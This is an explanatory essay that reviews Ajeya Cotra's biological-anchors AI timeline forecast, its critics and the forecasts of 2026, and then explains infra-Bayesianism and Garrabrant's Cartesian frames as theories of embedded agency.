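Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, said in a review under Cotra's post that it was the best thing ever written about AI timelines. He compared it to a climate model, and most other methods to extrapolating from past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He also thought it made very few assumptions. Someone who thinks data matters more than compute can still use it by raising the requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with one in data collection.

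But Kokotajlo thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower than Cotra's estimate and worried that it might fall faster than she projected. On her trends, each tenfold reduction in the requirement brings the date forward by about two and a half years, at least until spending reaches its limit. In 2021 he asked readers to imagine that the researchers of 2020 suddenly had a trillion times more compute, and argued that they could probably build transformative AI in one of several ways. People with many different opinions can use Cotra's framework to find where they disagree, but they can't use it to settle how much compute is required.

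Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the anchors were uninformative. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) argues that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find a new method long before brute force became affordable, so if current methods would take until the 2050s, that was a reason to expect something else to work first. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and found few dates from Yudkowsky, apart from the even odds on 2030 he had given the economist Bryan Caplan, not entirely seriously.

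Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained Cotra's method for general readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes. He told sceptics that the anchors bound the date but don't pinpoint it. He argued that training one giant model is an unusually crude way to build AI, so if even that becomes affordable this century, transformative AI will probably arrive by then, and a cleverer method would only bring it sooner.

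This is a good defence of the claim that transformative AI is likely by 2100. It is a weaker defence of Cotra's median, because an upper bound of 2050 is consistent with expecting transformative AI in either 2028 or 2048. Cotra had also published a probability of only about 10% by 2031, and Yudkowsky's objection applies directly to that estimate.

Cotra shortened her own forecast in August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Her median moved to about 2040, and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from roughly 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now set a lower threshold for transformative AI. She thought AI that could automate AI research would soon lead to the other transformative capabilities, and much of that research is programming, where feedback comes quickly. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons. She had also seen two more years of progress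 from scaling, without the failures that would have counted against it.

### Which inputs were wrong?

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared such forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had come close on both spending and the price of compute, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She had ignored the possibility that developers would run each training job for longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

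At 30% a year, the compute requirement halves roughly every two years and eight months, and at 200% it halves in under eight months. Using the faster rate in the medium-horizon calculation above, with no limit on the gains from algorithms, moves the crossing from 2045 to about 2032. Crox made a similar correction to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. The correction moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030.

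Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of six image-recognition networks by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative task that no model has yet performed. This made her estimate less accurate, because even the original rate of about 70% a year was much too low. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

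Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on the rate of algorithmic progress than on her other three inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted the warning in a critique, but his main complaint was that the model amounted to an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also noticed that Cotra had used single values for that rate and for the price trend. A range for each would have given early dates a higher probability and shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms.

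None of this tests the anchors, because nobody has yet trained a model that meets Cotra's definition. Alexander thinks they have held up fairly well. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the date. He also thinks the short horizon is ruled out, because METR's tests show that AIs can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is the wait between training signals. Cotra herself pointed out that a model that learned from short steps may be able to complete a long task, so the short-horizon anchor is still possible.

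A commenter on LessWrong was much less forgiving, objecting that more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to nematodes, which have no bearing on how much computing intelligence needs. The commenter argued that anyone who could leave that in had a faulty way of producing estimates, and that averaging those estimates couldn't help. The objection is strong against the evolution anchor but weaker against the medium-horizon one, which doesn't use the nematode figure.

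The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Alexander thinks it hasn't, and that deep learning succeeded sooner than Cotra expected. The reply cited models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. By one estimate, training GPT-5 took little more than twice the compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before, so much of the recent progress came from something outside Cotra's model. A commenter answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person and can't replace larger training runs indefinitely. Yudkowsky was right to expect AI earlier than Cotra did, but it is still unclear whether his reasons were correct.

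### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters still disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different things. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's view in November. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a survey from April and May.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
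|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that raises world economic growth about tenfold | Median about 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
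| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo and the project's other members changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a chance below 4% of such a large speed-up by November. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had changed direction before, moving to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026.

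The experts' median matches Cotra's only by coincidence. Their milestone does not include economic growth, and they were forecasting when most of the panel would agree it had been reached. They also gave only an 80% chance of that happening before 2100, so their overall median is probably a few years after 2050. They answered months before METR published its estimate. The same experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

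Cotra's milestone could come well after either of the AI Futures Project's. AI could outperform every expert in 2028 and still take years to raise economic growth to 30%, because factories, power stations and laboratories take time to build. Her 2050 median could therefore prove more accurate for the economy than it now looks for the technology.

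## How can a theory describe an agent that is part of a world too large for it to model?

Ngo described agency in words, and doubted that mathematics could capture high-level claims about agents' goals. Other Forum members were trying to improve the mathematics. The standard theory of learning agents assumes that the agent is outside its world, receiving observations and taking actions, and that one of its hypotheses about that world is exactly true. No real agent meets either assumption. A robot, for example, is a physical part of a world that contains far more than it can model, including other agents that may be trying to predict it. MIRI researchers call the problem of describing such agents embedded agency. Two theories that appeared on the Forum in late 2020 each address part of it. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't require any of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly true, and Cartesian frames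 allow the boundary between agent and world to be drawn in different ways.

### Why a Bayesian agent needs a true hypothesis

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before observing anything. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. After an observation, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero, the agent's predictions converge on the truth.

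The guarantee disappears under nonrealizability, when none of the hypotheses an agent can entertain is the true description of its world. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with even odds between the two, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the 90% hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Whenever heads are three ahead, the agent gives odds of 729 to 1 that the coin strongly favours heads. When tails are three ahead, it is just as sure that the coin strongly favours tails, and it will keep switching however long it watches.

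Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, argued on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that advanced agents will always be part of a world too large for them to model fully. An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. It therefore can't have a perfect model of itself or of a world that contains it.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published their alternative in August 2020, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members. It values each action by its expected utility under the worst member of the set, and takes the action with the highest such value:

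value of an action = the minimum, over all distributions P in the set, of expected utility under P

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. It can bet on heads or tails, winning 1 if it is right, or take 0.45 for certain.

| Choice | Value if the chance of heads is 0.4 | Value if it is 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
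| Bet on tails | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Take the sure amount | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent takes the sure amount. An agent that assigned a single probability to heads would not do this, because whatever that probability is, one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5.

An agent with its own fair coin could do better by flipping it to choose between the bets, which gives an expected 0.5 whatever the first coin's bias. Kosoy and Appel treat any source of randomness as part of the environment, where it might be biased or another agent might be able to read it, so their agents can't assume they have a fair coin.

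Sets of distributions also let an agent know one thing about the world without assuming anything about the rest. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. The hypothesis "all even bits are 0" is the set of every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1, so it leaves the odd bits open. A Bayesian would have to average these distributions into one, which would make definite predictions about the odd bits that could be badly wrong.

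The agent still has an ordinary prior over these sets. If the real world fits one of them, the agent can learn this and use it. One of the agent's hypotheses must still be true, but it only has to describe some regularity in the world, not all of it.

### Why updating needs an added constant

Kosoy and Appel showed with a small example that an agent can abandon its own best plan if it learns from an observation in the obvious way, using Bayes' rule to update every distribution in the set.

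The agent sees a fair coin land, then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and can't assign probabilities to them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" every time has an expected value of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an expected value of at least 0.5, and no other plan guarantees as much.

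Now the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer could earn 0, so it has no reason to prefer the one it planned. To stay consistent, it has to remember how much expected utility its plan would have earned on tails, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS:

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
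| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first number in each sum is the added constant, and the second is the reward after heads multiplied by the one-half chance of heads. So each member of the set needs a measure (a probability distribution whose total may be less than 1) and a constant. In general, an infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and the agent again judges the set by its worst member. The constant makes updating depend on the agent's goals and on what it would have done had things gone differently, neither of which affects an update by Bayes' rule.

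Kosoy later acknowledged that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993. She thinks the main novelty is combining sets of probabilities with the theory of reinforcement learning.

### Agents that face a predictor

Kosoy also claims that infra-Bayesianism gives the first fully formal version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. MIRI researchers had developed the decision theory for problems in which something predicts what the agent will do.

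In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Causal decision theory counts only what an action can cause. Since the money is already in place, the theory recommends taking both boxes, and agents who follow it leave with $1,000.

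Kosoy and Appel's solution, the "Nirvana trick", lets the predictor make any prediction, but adds a rule that the agent receives infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction can then never be the worst case. The worst case is $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. Since the predictor is reliable, the agent never sees anything that contradicts the made-up rule. Kosoy and Appel later found that they could replace the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event, and this makes the trick seem less arbitrary.

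One reader thought this was just evidential decision theory with wrong predictions ruled out. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would indicate about the world. The reader's description is correct for Newcomb's problem but not for counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays $1 million if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent whose policy is to pay gains $499,950 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential agent refuses because paying would only lose it money, while an infra-Bayesian agent still pays.

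Kosoy and Appel's basic theory covers only "pseudocausal" problems, in which nothing depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. This excludes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the closed box is transparent and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, the agent never sees it full and so can't show that the prediction was wrong. Kosoy and Appel can get around this limit by adding a little random noise to the agent's actions, but Kosoy called that solution "a little hacky".

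### Is worst-case reasoning too pessimistic?

A reader objected that in the worst case he might have a stroke within seconds, and he doesn't plan on that basis. Kosoy answered that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. One hypothesis can set a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly, so it is pessimistic only about what it can't learn.

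For example, suppose the agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be between 0.4 and 0.7 or between 0.8 and 0.9. It values a bet on heads at half of 0.4 plus half of 0.8, or 0.6. If the coin keeps landing heads 85% of the time, the agent gives more weight to the higher range and the value of the bet approaches 0.8.

This is a good answer when the uncertainty is between hypotheses, but it doesn't help when a designer puts too much into a single set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on two slot machines. In "risky" worlds, the machine that usually paid better sometimes cost the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as possibilities without probabilities, while the Bayesian agents had a prior.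 The researchers measured how much reward each agent lost compared with the best policy for the true world:

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian figures are for agents that always took the action they currently thought best. A cautious agent lost much less than a Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong. When the world was nearly always safe, the cautious agent lost about a hundred times as much as a Bayesian with the right prior.

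### From definitions to learning algorithms

A note on the 2020 introduction now tells newcomers not to start there, because the notation is obsolete and the posts are hard to learn from. It recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which begins with ordinary reinforcement learning and convex sets and introduces the added constants only in the last part.

Kosoy's research has moved towards proving how fast such agents can learn. She and her co-authors study bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees an outcome. In their version, each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every option, and an adversary may pick a different member each round. Their measure of success is regret:

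regret after T rounds = T × V − expected total reward

V is the most the learner could guarantee per round if it knew which hypothesis was true. This is a lower standard than the best possible result in the actual world, which helps make the proofs possible.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave an algorithm for a large class of these problems whose regret grows in proportion to √T, so after 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round is a tenth as large. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning over repeated episodes. Its upper and lower bounds on regret don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. The paper didn't provide an efficient algorithm.

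Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a practical algorithm for an infra-Bayesian learner in a special case, where rewards are linear and the options and outcomes each form a ball. This setting is much simpler than the worlds that motivated the theory. A simpler version of their learner keeps a running estimate of the average outcomes each option can produce. It tries any option for which it has no estimate, and otherwise chooses the one with the best worst case. When the results fall outside the estimate, it enlarges the estimate to include them. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving them would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

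### Cartesian frames

Infra-Bayesianism changes what an agent believes, but in its basic form still gives the agent a fixed set of actions and observations. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wanted to derive these from something simpler. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which he posted in October 2020, he starts with a set W of possible worlds, each of which can be a complete history. A Cartesian frame over W has three parts:

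- **A**, the set of options the agent can choose from.
- **E**, the set of ways the environment could be.
- **A map from A × E to W**, which gives the world that results from each pair.

A frame is therefore a table with options as rows, environments as columns and worlds as entries. It resembles the payoff table of a game, but has no payoffs and makes no claim about what the agent will choose. In his slides, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, used the example of an umbrella:

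| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent can *ensure* a property of the world if some row has the property in every column, and can *prevent* it if some row lacks it in every column. If it can do both, it *controls* the property. With only the top two rows, this agent controls whether it has an umbrella but can't ensure or prevent rain.

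An agent can *observe* a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches one of them in worlds with the property and the other in worlds without it. With only the top two rows, the agent can't observe rain, because it has no option to carry the umbrella only if it rains. The bottom two rows add the missing options, which makes rain observable and also lets the agent control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

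Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row has the same entry in that column, so the agent can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, and it controls nothing. Yet by the definition it can observe the meteor, because its options all have the same result in that column, so any of them meets the definition's requirement there. To recover the ordinary sense in which the agent controls its umbrella, Garrabrant has to assume that no meteor strikes.

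He proved that if a frame has at least one possible environment, no property is both controllable and observable. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it had an umbrella. It could then combine the options "always carry an umbrella" and "never carry an umbrella" into "carry an umbrella if and only if I don't have one". In any environment, that option would have to produce a world where the agent both has and lacks an umbrella. The proof needs at least one environment because without one there is no world in which the contradiction could occur.

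This gives "observe" an unusual meaning. A bystander with only one option can observe everything, because it has no choices to adapt, while an agent that controls everything can observe nothing of interest. Garrabrant saw a hint of time in this, since what an agent observes has to be settled before what it controls. In chess, for example, White's opening move can't depend on Black's reply, so the reply isn't observable in a frame that covers White's whole game. If the modeller treats the opening move as part of the environment, White's remaining choices can depend on the reply, so the reply becomes observable.

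### One world, several agents

A modeller can put many frames on the same set of worlds by drawing the line around the agent in different places. Rohin Shah gave the example of Alice and Bob, who can each press the same button, where all that matters is whether anyone presses it. If the modeller treats them as a team, the team controls this completely. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment. She can ensure that someone presses the button but can't prevent it, because Bob might press it anyway.

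Shah liked the theory. People in AI safety had been discussing for some time where to draw that line, and he thought this was the first good formal way to compare the possibilities. He also thought the main results made sense without the heavy notation, but he left the general definition of a subagent out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive. He warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. The theory assumes free choice from the start, so it can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. A modeller first has to choose what to treat as an agent, and can choose even the atmosphere.

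In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers as a more general form of the decision table. They suggested using it to study groups, since a company, its sales department and an assistant in that department can each be an agent in a different frame. They also showed how to compare agents. For example, a driver who can take the coast road or the highway discovers a country road as well. She can still take either of the old roads with the same results in every kind of weather, so she is at least as powerful as before.

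By then Garrabrant had moved on to finite factored sets, which he discussed in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). This theory leaves the agent out of its foundations too. It describes a set of worlds as combinations of independent factors, and one property comes before another if it depends on only some of the factors the other depends on. If the factors are two coin flips, the first flip comes before the property "the flips match", which depends on both. But the same four worlds can also be described using "the first flip" and "the flips match" as the factors. Then "the flips match" comes before the second flip, which depends on both factors. The order of events therefore depends on which factors the modeller chooses, just as a world has no single correct agent in Cartesian frames.
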